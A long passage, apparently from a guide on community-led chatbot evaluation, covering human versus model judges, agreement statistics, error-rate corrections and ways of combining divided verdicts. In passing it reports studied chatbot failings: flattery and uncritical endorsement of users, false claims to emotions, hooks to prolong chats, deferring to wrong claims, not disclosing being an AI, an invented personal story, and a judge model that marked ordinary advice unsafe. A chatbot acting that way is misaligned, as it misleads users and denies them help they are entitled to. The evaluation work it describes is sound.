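The researchers began with five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already launched chatbots. They planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the organisations had too little time for that, so the interviews became open conversations. The researchers then used their notes to group people's health questions into eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older relatives.

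Karya then hired five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. All fifteen were between 19 and 36, eleven were women, and all but one had been to university. They wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. In one, someone asks whether a friend is right that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. In another, a person with diabetes doesn't feel like taking tablets and wants to control it without them.

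The researchers put every question to three models, the Indian model Sarvam-M, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which gave 2,430 answers. A group of 23 native speakers judged these, including 12 of the people who had written questions. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four dimensions and recorded a voice note to explain each choice:

- **Clarity and fluency:** Is the language clear, correct and easy to understand?
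- **Helpfulness and relevance:** Does the answer address the question and give useful information?
- **Accuracy:** Does the information seem trustworthy, going by general knowledge?
- **Completeness and conciseness:** Does the answer give enough detail without rambling?

In a separate task, the workers compared two answers to the same question, chose the one they preferred and said why, without any guidelines on what makes an answer good.

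Two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also did both tasks. Their scores were stable but bunched near the top of the scale, whereas people gave lower and more varied scores. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was about 0.07 for the models and 0.27 for people. On individual answers, the two models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human scores. The correlation with human scores was lowest for helpfulness (0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M) and highest for accuracy (0.16 and 0.11).

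People marked answers down for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language that the model judges tended to overlook. Human scores varied most on completeness, and varied about one and a half times as much in Malayalam as in Hindi. *DIWALI* (2025), on adapting texts to Indian culture, also reports that model judges scored cultural relevance higher than Indian evaluators did.

The average scores from people and models put the three chatbots in broadly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. The paired comparisons were less consistent: people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The researchers had included Sarvam-M as a judge partly to see whether it would favour itself, but it gave its highest win rate to Qwen3.

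Hamna and colleagues take the wider spread of human scores as a sign of finer judgement. Some of it could equally come from strict and lenient raters, as in the film study, and the researchers don't report how often two workers gave the same answer the same score. Such noise limits how well any judge can match people, because even a perfect judge would correlate with human scores only at the square root of their reliability. If that reliability were 0.30, the best single-worker figure in the film study, the limit would be about 0.55. Noise alone would bring a perfect judge down to 0.13 only if the reliability were below 0.02. The models were therefore probably missing something real, unless the workers hardly agreed with one another.

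The workers said accuracy was hard to assess, even when they only had to judge whether an answer seemed trustworthy. A "yes" means the answer convinced a young speaker of the language, who may have no medical training. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate rubric for accuracy and safety.

### Whose criteria were they?

The organisations told the researchers that a good answer should begin by trying to learn what the user has left out. It should be reassuring without being prescriptive, avoid a hasty diagnosis, and take account of the user's family and social circumstances. The researchers condensed this advice into four less distinctive dimensions that non-experts could apply to single replies.

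A chatbot could give the person with diabetes who doesn't want to take tablets a clear and accurate list of foods to avoid. That reply might score "yes" on all four dimensions even if the chatbot never asked how high the person's blood sugar is or why they dislike the tablets. The organisations would probably have wanted it to ask. A worker could mark the reply down as unhelpful, but the rubric's wording doesn't require that.

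The organisations also disagreed. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic tone that steers people to a nearby clinic, and another wanted complete facts with references. The rubric doesn't specify which approach is better, so each worker had to decide. Hamna and colleagues plan to invite organisations to review the rubric in later rounds.

The community's influence is clearest in the questions, which a laboratory probably wouldn't have written, and in the paired comparisons, where workers used their own standards. The four scoring dimensions are largely the researchers' and would suit a health test almost anywhere. Using them is a reasonable compromise for comparing chatbots across three languages. But a community that wants to know whether chatbots follow its own advice would have to keep that advice in the criteria, for example as "If the person refuses a treatment, the response asks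 why."

The workers also represent a limited part of the population. They all use chatbots regularly and most are graduates, while the organisations often serve rural and low-income people. The organisations told the researchers that their own views were no substitute for those of actual users.

### The person who asked

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, collect verdicts from users. MonitrLLM is a browser extension that runs beside ChatGPT. After a conversation, the user clicks its icon and fills in a short form with a description of the conversation, its purpose, how it went, a link to it and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The system uses the link to fetch the whole conversation and stores it with the answers. Users don't need an account, and they can view or delete their reports later. The code is public, so another community can change the questions or adapt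 the extension to a different chatbot.

Twenty-six students at a university in the north-eastern United States tried it for two weeks and sent in 206 reports. Twelve links no longer worked, which left 194 conversations. Two of the researchers read each one and counted it as a failure only if the student's rating or note showed that they hadn't achieved their goal.

Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194 conversations (23%) were failures. Only about 12 conversations had a rating of 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the failures had a rating of 3 or more. An auditor who checked only conversations with low ratings would have missed most of the failures.

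The students' notes also changed how the transcripts could be interpreted. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single message. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and successful ones 3.1, although a long exchange can look like a sign of interest. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4. Nothing in the transcript suggested a problem, but the student noted that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time.

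The researchers read the students' notes before they read the conversations, so the pilot doesn't show how many failures a reader would have found from the transcripts alone. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23% failure rate applies only to those they thought worth reporting. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves, although they want communities to set their own questions in future.

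Askers can only report the problems they notice. One student spotted that the section numbers in an answer came from an old edition, but another might have copied them without checking. The students also judged whether ChatGPT met their own goals, which is a different question from whether it followed a rule.

### What professionals notice

Professionals can recognise some problems that lay people miss even when looking for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice, to measure how often a reply endorsed the poster's own account, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 US adults recruited through Prolific judged replies from the same set.

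Both counselling raters found endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters noticed it in 18 of them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed more across the larger collection. These raters were judging replies to other people's posts, and someone in distress may be even less likely to object to a reply that takes their side.

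The counselling raters' agreement on endorsement was limited (kappa 0.40), though higher than the lay raters' agreement on a similar measure (0.08), so a second professional might have caught different cases. Chi and colleagues add that endorsement can be appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly. A counsellor can identify endorsement in a reply, but a support group could still decide that it wants its chatbot to take members' side.

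Professional time is expensive, but a professional doesn't need to read every reply. In *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*, CIP describes Weval, its free platform for testing popular models against criteria that practitioners write for their own fields. The article promotes CIP's own tool, and its doctor in Mumbai and teacher in Montana are imaginary, so it is not evidence that the results are good. Dividing the work this way still makes sense. The housing lawyer could spend an hour on the list of protected accounts and the borderline examples, and other people could then apply them to hundreds of replies.

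### Giving each question to a suitable judge

The tenants would do best with different judges for different criteria. Anyone with the correct number can check the advice-line criterion. A careful outsider could probably apply the rent criterion, provided that members first judge some of the same replies and reach the same verdicts as the outsider. Several members should continue to judge the neighbour rule, and the lawyer should check the legal advice. The chatbot could also ask each tenant afterwards whether she got what she needed.

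Researchers are most useful for designing the test and training the judges. They are a poor choice to give the final verdicts when they also wrote the definitions, as in the opioid audit.

### Can members judge their own chatbot fairly?

Members may go easy on a chatbot that they helped to build or that saves them work, and some may fail anything a machine writes. Either bias would distort the results. Neither Samiksha nor the MonitrLLM pilot tested for it, and the workers in Samiksha had no tool of their own to favour. Workers may also be lenient because they think they are being tested, since Hamna and colleagues found that workers criticised answers more freely once they understood that they were the evaluators.

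The committee can look for bias by mixing in replies written by volunteers, without telling the judges who wrote each one. Suppose one judge fails 12 of 30 chatbot replies and 11 of 30 volunteer replies. She is strict but treats both alike. Another judge fails 12 chatbot replies and two volunteer replies. If the other judges show the same gap, the chatbot is probably worse. If only she shows it, the committee should look at the words she copied out as evidence. To find lenient judges, the committee can include a few replies that plainly break a rule and see who passes them. Müller and colleagues checked for careless workers in a similar way, by giving each one a conversation known to be poor.

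A judge may also guess which replies came from the chatbot, so this check isn't foolproof. It works best for the rent rule, because whether a reply includes the warning doesn't depend on who wrote it. Bias can affect the verdict on neighbourliness much more, so the committee could report how people with different attitudes to the chatbot voted on it.

Hostility to AI can be a reasoned position rather than a bias that needs correcting. A member who thinks a tenants' association shouldn't use a chatbot has an argument that the committee ought to hear when it discusses whether to have one. But that argument is no reason to record that a reply lacks a warning when the warning is there. Asking each judge a separate question about whether the association should use the chatbot at all lets such members record their objection.

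Replacing community members with outsiders would swap one set of interests for another. A crowdworker paid by the task gains by finishing quickly, and a developer's staff gain if the product passes.

### Who does the work, and who pays?

Judging is work, and the people whom a chatbot is meant to serve often have little time to spare. Recent studies have paid very differently for it:

| Study | Who took part | What they received |
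|---|---|---|
| Hamna and colleagues | Speakers of the three languages | 10 rupees per question written, 20 rupees per evaluation task |
| Hamna and colleagues | Five civil-society organisations | Nothing |
| Ojewale and colleagues | 26 students | Entry in a raffle for six $50 gift cards |
| Müller and colleagues | 124 crowdworkers | £3.75 for about 23 minutes, or over £9 an hour |
| *Who's Asking?* | Crowdworkers | About $12 an hour |

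Workers earn 20 rupees per task, but Hamna and colleagues don't report how long a task takes. If reading an answer and recording four voice notes takes five minutes, a worker earns 240 rupees an hour, and if it takes ten, 120. If each task covers one answer, one round of the 2,430 answers costs 48,600 rupees, a little under 600 US dollars. The raffle prizes in the MonitrLLM pilot averaged about $1.50 per report, and at least 20 of the 26 students won nothing.

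The organisations in Samiksha were willing to join a few hour-long discussions but lacked the capacity to apply a detailed rubric to answers. Hamna and colleagues plan to pay them as their role grows, and to hire experts through their networks.

For the tenants, checking 200 replies against three criteria means 600 checks. At a minute each, that takes ten hours, or twenty if two people judge every reply, which would cost £180 at £9 an hour. Without pay, the work will tend to fall to members with free evenings. They are unlikely to include the tenant with two jobs and rent arrears, whose view of a frightening letter matters most. In a recovery group, the work can also be painful because it means reading many replies about relapse.

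Some members will reasonably prefer to volunteer, as they do for everything else the association runs. Payment can also make other members suspicious, particularly if it comes from the company that sells the chatbot. The association could address both concerns by offering every judge the same hourly fee, whatever their verdicts, and letting them decline it. If the company will use the verdicts to improve its product, it should pay the fees, preferably through the association so that it has no say in who judges.

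The committee can also reduce the work by searching the replies by computer. One search can look for the advice line's number, and another, for words about rent, can find replies that might suggest withholding rent, although it could miss a phrase such as "stop the standing order". Once the committee has found the 31 replies to which the rent rule applies, two members could each judge them all in about half an hour.

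## Can a language model judge in the community's place?

Two members can read 31 replies in half an hour, but they can't read 3,000 every month. A model judge can do that overnight at little cost. The association would then have to check whether the model's verdicts match those its members would have given.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge has usually had no special training, so all its information about the rule comes from its prompt. For the rent rule, the prompt would contain the committee's finished criterion almost word for word: when the rule applies, what passes, and the two borderline examples. The member's message and the chatbot's reply come next, followed by instructions to quote evidence from the reply, give a short reason, and end with "pass", "fail" or "not applicable". A small program then adds the verdict to the count.

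The model should give its reason before its verdict, because a language model writes in order and a reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Even then, the reason may not be what produced the verdict. The words the model copies from the reply are more useful than its reason because a community member can check them against the reply.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 chatbots against nine requirements meant to stop them from fostering unhealthy attachment, such as not claiming to have a body and not flattering the user. The requirements came from the researchers, with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff at AI companies, so they are not community rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged each reply against each requirement in a separate prompt, at its least random setting.

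For the four newest chatbots, the team's program could not read the judge's output in 674 of 12,588 checks, about 5%, and the team ran those again with a different prompt. When Claude Opus 5.5 refused or failed to answer, the team counted the reply as breaking no requirement. That makes sense in a test for harmful behaviour, but it would be wrong for the advice-line rule, because a member whose court papers are due on Friday would get no number to call.

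### Accurate according to whom?

Researchers can assess a judge's agreement with reference labels by comparing it with how well two people agree on the same replies. In Huang and colleagues' first check, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. Claude agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had GPT-4o sort 60,000 chatbot outputs in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them. GPT-4o's kappa with the annotators was 0.64, compared with 0.67 between annotators.

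Both judges agreed with a person nearly as well as a second person would have. But the people in the first study belonged to the research group, and the team had rewritten its prompts until Claude's verdicts matched its own reading of each requirement. The kappa of 0.71 shows that Claude can apply that reading. Someone who uses a companion chatbot every day might think "I'm glad you told me" is polite, not a false claim to have feelings, and Claude's verdicts would then agree less with that person's labels.

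The labels should therefore come from the people whose verdicts the model will replace. For the rent rule, those people are the community's members, not the housing lawyer.

An average over several criteria can also mislead. Huang and colleagues ran a second check with 20 new replies for each requirement, and these are some of the kappas:

| Requirement | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
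|---|---|---|---|
| No invented personal history | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| No claims to emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| No hooks to prolong the chat | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| No flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| No deferring to wrong claims | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| All nine requirements | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The individual figures are rough because each row covers only 20 replies, but the pattern makes sense. The text of a reply shows whether it claims to have had a childhood, but judging whether praise is excessive depends on how good the user's work was. People agreed with each other about flattery 90% of the time, and no model judge agreed with them more than 70% of the time.

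### Too generous or too strict

Model judges don't always err in the same direction, which makes their errors harder for a community to adjust for. The clearest case of judges scoring too generously is *DIWALI*, in which seven small language models rewrote American school maths problems for Indian readers. Five annotators from five parts of India rated 50 rewrites from each model for cultural relevance, from 0 to 5. Two model judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, used the same scale, and both gave all seven models higher average scores than the annotators did, by 0.50 to 2.46 points.

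Subtracting a fixed amount from the judges' scores would not have corrected them. The annotators' averages ran from 0.75 to 2.68, while the Mistral judge's all fell between 3.17 and 3.35. The Mistral judge gave 3.21 to the model that the annotators had rated 0.75. Both judges ranked the Mistral model's own rewrites first, though the annotators ranked them fourth.

The researchers suspect that the judges overvalued simple name changes. One rewrite turned Billy, who sells DVDs on a Tuesday, into Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali, and left the rest of the story unchanged. The prompt may also have contributed, since it ended with a sample answer that awarded 5 for everything and asked for each score before the explanation. The judges had only one-line definitions of the points on the scale, while the annotators had worked examples. Both judges are small models by today's standards, and the annotators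 often disagreed with one another (kappa 0.21 to 0.59). *DIWALI* is a good reason to check a judge before using it, but it doesn't show how generously a current model would score with a better prompt.

Other judges are too strict. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots for advice in everyday situations across 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. Two judges, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, labelled each answer aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with a norm from a published country profile. Three annotators each labelled 35 answers, 20 of which were the same for all three. The judges matched 85.7% and 86.7% of the annotators' labels (kappa 0.72 and 0.73).

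The annotators agreed with 96% of the "aligned" verdicts, so the judges rarely passed an answer that a person would not. Each judge disagreed with the annotators on about 15 of the 105 labels, and in at most about four of these the judge had called an answer aligned when the person hadn't. But the judges and annotators all worked from the written profile, so the check doesn't show whether Indonesians would recognise the norm.

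The two model judges agreed with each other on 94.4% of all answers (kappa 0.88), more often than either agreed with people. Two models can make the same mistake, so a second model judge is a poor substitute for a community member.

A third kind of error is to reject an acceptable answer because it differs from the expected one. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,191 riddles, each with one short reference answer, that native speakers wrote for 62 communities. In one German riddle, the reader has to name "the German 9/11", and the reference answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. A program that accepted only exact matches would reject "Schicksalstag der Deutschen", although a German reader would probably accept it.

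Nguyen and colleagues found that exact matching missed many valid answers and changed the ranking of the chatbots. They had native speakers in 57 communities label 68,067 different answers, which covered 59% of all responses. Fixed rules and two model judges that the team checked against people scored most of the rest. Few communities could do this much human labelling, but a community can avoid giving its judge a single ideal answer to match. For example, "a court could order you to leave" should pass the rent criterion, even though it contains neither "evicted" nor "lose the home".

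For the rent rule, a judge that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient. A volunteer can read a wrongly failed reply in a minute, but if the judge passes a reply without a warning, a tenant may not learn of the risk until the bailiffs arrive.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

A judge should give the same verdict on the same reply in another language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on this in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They took GPT-4o mini's replies to 300 requests, mostly for advice or automated decisions, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. They translated each exchange into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about every version, such as whether the reply gave enough warnings and whether it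 took account of cultural cues in the request.

The judges were least reliable on the cultural question. On the advice requests, Llama 3.3's verdicts matched across languages 96% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, because it nearly always gave the same answer and the exceptions followed no pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an alpha of 0.75 on the same question. The judges were more consistent on warnings and explanations, which can be seen directly in the text. Some of the differences may come from the translations.

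GPT-4o mini gave identical verdicts in all six languages on whether the advice replies were safe. This consistency alone proves little about whether the verdicts were right, because a judge that passed every reply would be just as consistent.

Haiku, unlike the other judges, marked most of the advice replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The judges seem to have understood "safe" differently, since the prompt didn't define it. If a community leaves a word like that undefined, its meaning will depend on which model is chosen as judge. If some tenants write in Polish or Bengali, Polish and Bengali speakers in the association should also label some replies before anyone relies on a judge in those languages.

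The order of the text in a prompt may also affect the verdicts. When one prompt contains several criteria, as in *DIWALI* and in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the judge's first verdict could influence the ones it writes after it. Giving each criterion its own prompt removes that risk, but the judge might still favour whichever option the prompt defines first. The committee can test this by running 100 replies twice, once with "pass" defined first and once with "fail" first. If nine verdicts change, those nine depended on the order of the definitions, and members should read the replies themselves.

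Small changes in the user's message also affect results. Huang and colleagues reworded each of 18 messages in three ways and had six chatbots answer every version. The verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons, or 22%. The chatbots wrote new replies each time, so some of the changes reflect real differences between replies. Verdicts changed in each direction almost equally often, so the overall rate barely moved.

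### Scoring by resemblance

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) scores replies by comparing them with ones the community has accepted, without a prompt or written criteria. The method converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new post, it finds the most similar earlier posts in the community and the replies the community accepted there. A candidate reply scores highly if it is close to many of those accepted replies, and poorly if the community has accepted nothing like it before.

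Gerard and Volkova tested the scores on pairs of replies from five subreddits, including r/AskHistorians and r/legaladvice, and the scores tracked members' preferences as shown by their votes. They mainly use the scores to train chatbots, and they report that annotators, domain experts and model judges all preferred the resulting replies to those from other methods. This is evidence that a machine can learn a community's expectations from its members' behaviour, without an outsider writing the criteria.

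Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is not endorsement, because it reflects the most active members and the moderators. The score is also limited as an audit tool because it doesn't identify which rule a reply broke. It could also reward the wrong replies. GPT-4's invented story about quitting Suboxone, for example, would probably resemble the true stories that members of recovery forums accept. A small association may not have enough past replies to compare with. But if the tenants' volunteers have answered members by email for years, the method could pick out chatbot replies that are unlike anything a volunteer wrote, and members could read those first.

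### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Even an accurate judge can report a badly wrong rate when few answers meet a rule. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) meet the rule. If it passes 80% of those 50 (40 answers) and wrongly passes 5% of the other 950 (47.5 on average), it reports an average of 87.5 passes, or 8.75% instead of 5%.

This judge grades 94% of the answers correctly, but a judge that failed every answer would be correct on 95% of them. This judge's pass rate is 75% higher than the true rate, and more than half of the answers it passes should have failed.

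If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let *p* be the true share of answers that meet the rule, *s* the share of those that the judge passes, and *f* the share of the remaining answers that it wrongly passes. The reported rate *r* is the sum of the correct and the mistaken passes:

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

Solving for *p* gives

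*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, *p* = (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 0.05, the true 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction fails if *s* equals *f*, because the judge is then equally likely to pass a good answer and a bad one.

The weak point is that someone has to estimate *s* and *f* from labelled answers. A random sample of 50 would contain two or three answers that meet the rule, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. With two, the judge catches both, one or neither, so the estimate of *s* can only be 100%, 50% or 0%, and never the true 80%. The estimate of *f* comes from the other 48 answers, of which the judge may wrongly pass none, or two, or four. The corrected rate then varies enormously:

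| Wrong passes among the 48 | Judge caught both good answers | Judge caught one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Every figure in the table comes from the same judge and the same 1,000 answers, so the figures differ only because of chance in the sampling. When the sample has two good answers, the corrected rate falls between 3% and 7% only about 38% of the time. If the judge fails both good answers and wrongly passes two others, the formula gives a corrected rate of −110%.

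To estimate *s* to within ten percentage points, the association would need about 60 answers that meet the rule. If 5% of answers meet it, the association would have to label about 1,200 random answers to find that many, which is more than the whole audit.

Sampling by the judge's verdict takes less labelling. Members first read all of the roughly 88 answers that the judge passed and find that 40 are good. They then read a random 200 of the 912 that it failed. They can expect to find about two good answers there, each representing about 4.6 answers, so the judge probably missed about nine. Adding these to the 40 gives 49 good answers out of 1,000, or 4.9%. Because two is a small count, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 33, which puts the true rate between about 4% and 7%. This method uses fewer than 300 labels and gives a far more precise estimate than the sample of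 50 could.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the opioid audit's result for citing sources, a check that 5.14% of GPT-4's replies passed. If the audit's judge wrongly passed 5% of the replies that cited nothing, almost all of those passes would be errors.

A corrected rate only estimates what the people who supplied the labels would have found. It also applies to just one judge paired with one chatbot, because the judge may be more or less accurate with another chatbot's phrasing.

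### What to publish about the judge

Readers can't make such a correction, or tell whether it was needed, unless the auditor publishes enough about the judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. Some concern technical details, such as the model version and date of use. Others concern whose values the criteria embed, what harm a wrong result could do, and how the users plan to maintain or retire the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that agreement with a chosen set of labels covers only one aspect of validity.

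Two things to check are whether the users changed the criteria after trying out the judge and, if so, when they stopped. Suppose a committee labels 60 replies and rewrites the prompt until the judge matches 57 of them. That 95% agreement tends to overstate how well the judge will do on new replies, because the prompt was fitted to those 60. The committee should set aside another 60 that nobody looks at until the wording is final, then test the judge on them.

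Forty-five questions are a lot for a volunteer committee. A shorter record would still let members and the chatbot's developer check the work, provided that it includes:

- the judge's name, version and date of use, with the full prompt
- who supplied the reference labels, and how many passes and fails they found for each criterion
- the four counts that compare the judge's verdicts with those labels
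- how the committee treated missing and unreadable verdicts

### Which rules a model can screen

The studies suggest using a model to judge a criterion only if the model agrees with members about as often as members agree with one another. The committee should check this separately for each criterion, because Claude would have passed on invented personal histories and failed on flattery.

Checking the advice-line rule barely requires a model, because a computer search that ignores spaces and dashes can find the number. A model may help spot which messages mention a deadline.

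The rent rule suits screening because the evidence is in the words of the reply. The prompt can instruct the model to fail doubtful replies. Members then read every reply that it failed and a random sample of those that it passed or marked not applicable. Members could just as well read 200 replies without the model, but with 3,000, of which about 465 would mention withholding rent at the rate seen so far, it would save them most of the reading.

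Members should still judge the neighbour rule themselves. Model judges did worst on flattery, deference and cultural sensitivity, the tested criteria most like it. The Samiksha comparison also supports this. Members should check the simple rules too, because the image-rubric judge's trouble with braille shows that a model can fail even on a criterion that sounds factual.

A check of the judge stays valid only while neither the judge nor the chatbot changes. When Huang and colleagues had two models judge the same replies from Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 found that they broke 28.5% of the requirements, and GPT-5.4 found 41.2%. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed with the judge, so the choice of judge matters less to a community that only wants to know which chatbot is best. But an association that follows one chatbot from month to month could mistake a change of judge for a decline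 in the chatbot.

The committee can guard against this by keeping about 100 replies with members' verdicts, including many deliberately collected failures. When the judge changes, the committee runs the new one on these replies and on those from the last audit, so that members can see how much of any difference comes from the judge. This takes no new labels. The provider may force the change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, was no longer available when Huang and colleagues ran one of their later experiments, so they had to use its successor.

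When the chatbot changes, members need to label fresh replies, because the old ones don't show how accurately the judge assesses the new chatbot's phrasing. An update that looks like an improvement can still be worse on one rule. Claude Opus 5.5 broke slightly fewer requirements overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but it failed to disclose that it was an AI more often, by 16.3 percentage points.

None of these studies measured how quickly a judge's accuracy drifts, so any timetable is partly a guess. A monthly run on the 100 stored replies costs almost nothing and would catch a change that the provider hadn't announced. New labels every three months, and after every announced update to the chatbot, seem a reasonable load for volunteers. The stored verdicts can also go out of date. If another member loses a flat after a warning that the committee had passed, the committee may start to fail such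 warnings. It would then have to relabel the old replies before testing the judge on them again.

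## What happens when community judges and outside annotators disagree?

Ten people check the reply about the broken heating against the committee's first draft of the rent criterion, which asks only whether the reply states that the tenant could be evicted. Three are members who remember the boiler winter, and they fail the reply because they think "could put her tenancy at risk" is too faint a warning. The other seven are paid outside annotators, and they pass it. The majority vote labels the reply compliant, and a reader who sees only that label can't tell that all three members thought the reply broke the rule.

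Losing the members' verdicts also distorts any evaluation that uses the pooled label. A model judge that agrees with the members in these cases is marked wrong. The chatbot's measured failure rate can change too. Of the 31 replies that mention withholding rent, the members might fail 12 and the pooled panel only 7, which would lower the rate from 39% to 23% with no change in the chatbot.

Adding more outside annotators makes this worse. For the panel to fail the reply, at least three of the seven outsiders have to side with the members. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the panel fails the reply about 15% of the time. With fourteen outsiders, at least six would have to side with the members, which happens about 4% of the time. A bigger panel usually gives a more consistent label, but here it only makes the outsiders' view more likely to prevail.

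### Ways of combining divided verdicts

Majority vote suits questions with one right answer. If nine raters find the advice line's number in a reply and one doesn't, that one has probably overlooked it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a paper on subjective labelling, notes that majority vote also assumes a rater's judgements of different items are independent. In practice a strict rater tends to be strict throughout, so the label can depend on who happened to receive the item. For example, if community members would fail a faint warning and outside annotators would pass it, a five-person panel would fail it with three members but pass it with only one.

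The simplest alternative is to report the two sets of verdicts separately. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) did this for 6,822 machine-written, social-media-style posts about eight groups such as Muslims, Black people and women. For each post, six US crowdworkers, three from the group mentioned and three from outside it, rated how toxic the post was to that group. The insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

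Suvarna and colleagues distinguish "missed harm", where outsiders overlook a harm that members see, from "amplified harm", where outsiders see harm in something members consider benign. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, but outsiders more often missed the harm in posts about Asian people. The seven strangers who passed the faint warning missed a harm. Strangers would amplify harm if they failed a reply for a rude joke about the landlord that the members enjoyed.

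Some of the 27.5% must be noise. Two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree, probably on quite a few posts, since Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings was only 0.30 to 0.47. An association that reports by group should therefore check how often its members disagree with one another.

Community members may disagree a great deal with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label posts containing slurs that their communities have reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur. Chance and colleagues conclude that membership alone does not make someone's labels a reliable standard. The sample is small, and the annotators were recruited through networks for AI researchers, received no training and often couldn't tell from a post who was speaking. A clear definition and more context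 would probably have raised their agreement, but would be unlikely to have removed disagreement rooted in the differences in personal history that came up in the interviews.

Researchers can also predict how individual raters would judge a text. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained one model to predict how offensive a person would find a text, from 0 to 4, given a short description of that person's background and opinions. A second model predicted which group the text was about. Together, the models estimate how members of that group would rate the text, even if few of them were among the raters.

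Adding descriptions of the raters reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69, and in predicting the target group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. Both errors are still more than half a point on a five-point scale, and the model that guessed the target group was exactly right in only 58% of the texts that the researchers checked by hand. Race, an opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and the kinds of social media a person uses predicted ratings about as well as a full set of demographic questions, so a community that tried this could collect less personal information.

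Such a model assumes that people's verdicts follow from their recorded traits. Fleisig and colleagues warn that it can treat a group as a monolith, and that it can aid but not replace asking the group's members. They suggest using it to find texts on which a group probably disagrees with the majority, then asking people to judge those texts. An association with 3,000 replies a month could do the same, with its members reading the replies on which they are most likely to disagree with outside annotators.

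Some research comes closer to replacing community judges with a model. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) prompts a language model to rate the harm in a chatbot's last reply from the perspective of an annotator with given demographics. The rating is a guess about what a community member would say, and a committee that published it as a member's verdict would mislead its readers.

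Raters can also be grouped by how often they agree, regardless of who they are. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), models trained on such clusters did better than models trained on majority labels or on each rater separately. For the tenants, clustering might show that the main division is between people who have been to court over a flat and people who haven't, and that some outside annotators judge as the members do. But this requires many verdicts from each rater, which a small association may not have.

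All these methods leave each rater's verdict unchanged. Discussion lets raters hear one another's reasons and change their minds. This approach assumes that everyone can speak freely and that people are persuaded by good arguments rather than by who makes them.

### Wikibench: label alone, then argue

The best-documented procedure of this kind comes from Wikipedia. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) used it to test software that detects vandalism. Testing chatbots poses the same judging problem, because someone has to decide whether an item meets the community's standard.

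Wikipedia's volunteers rely on models to pick out edits that may damage an article. Labels for training and testing these models used to come from Wikilabels, an outside website where a single editor judged each edit and had no way to discuss it. Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians and then built Wikibench into the pages where editors already check recent changes. For each edit, an editor records whether it damages the article, whether its author acted in good faith, and whether they have low confidence in either answer. They can also add a note.

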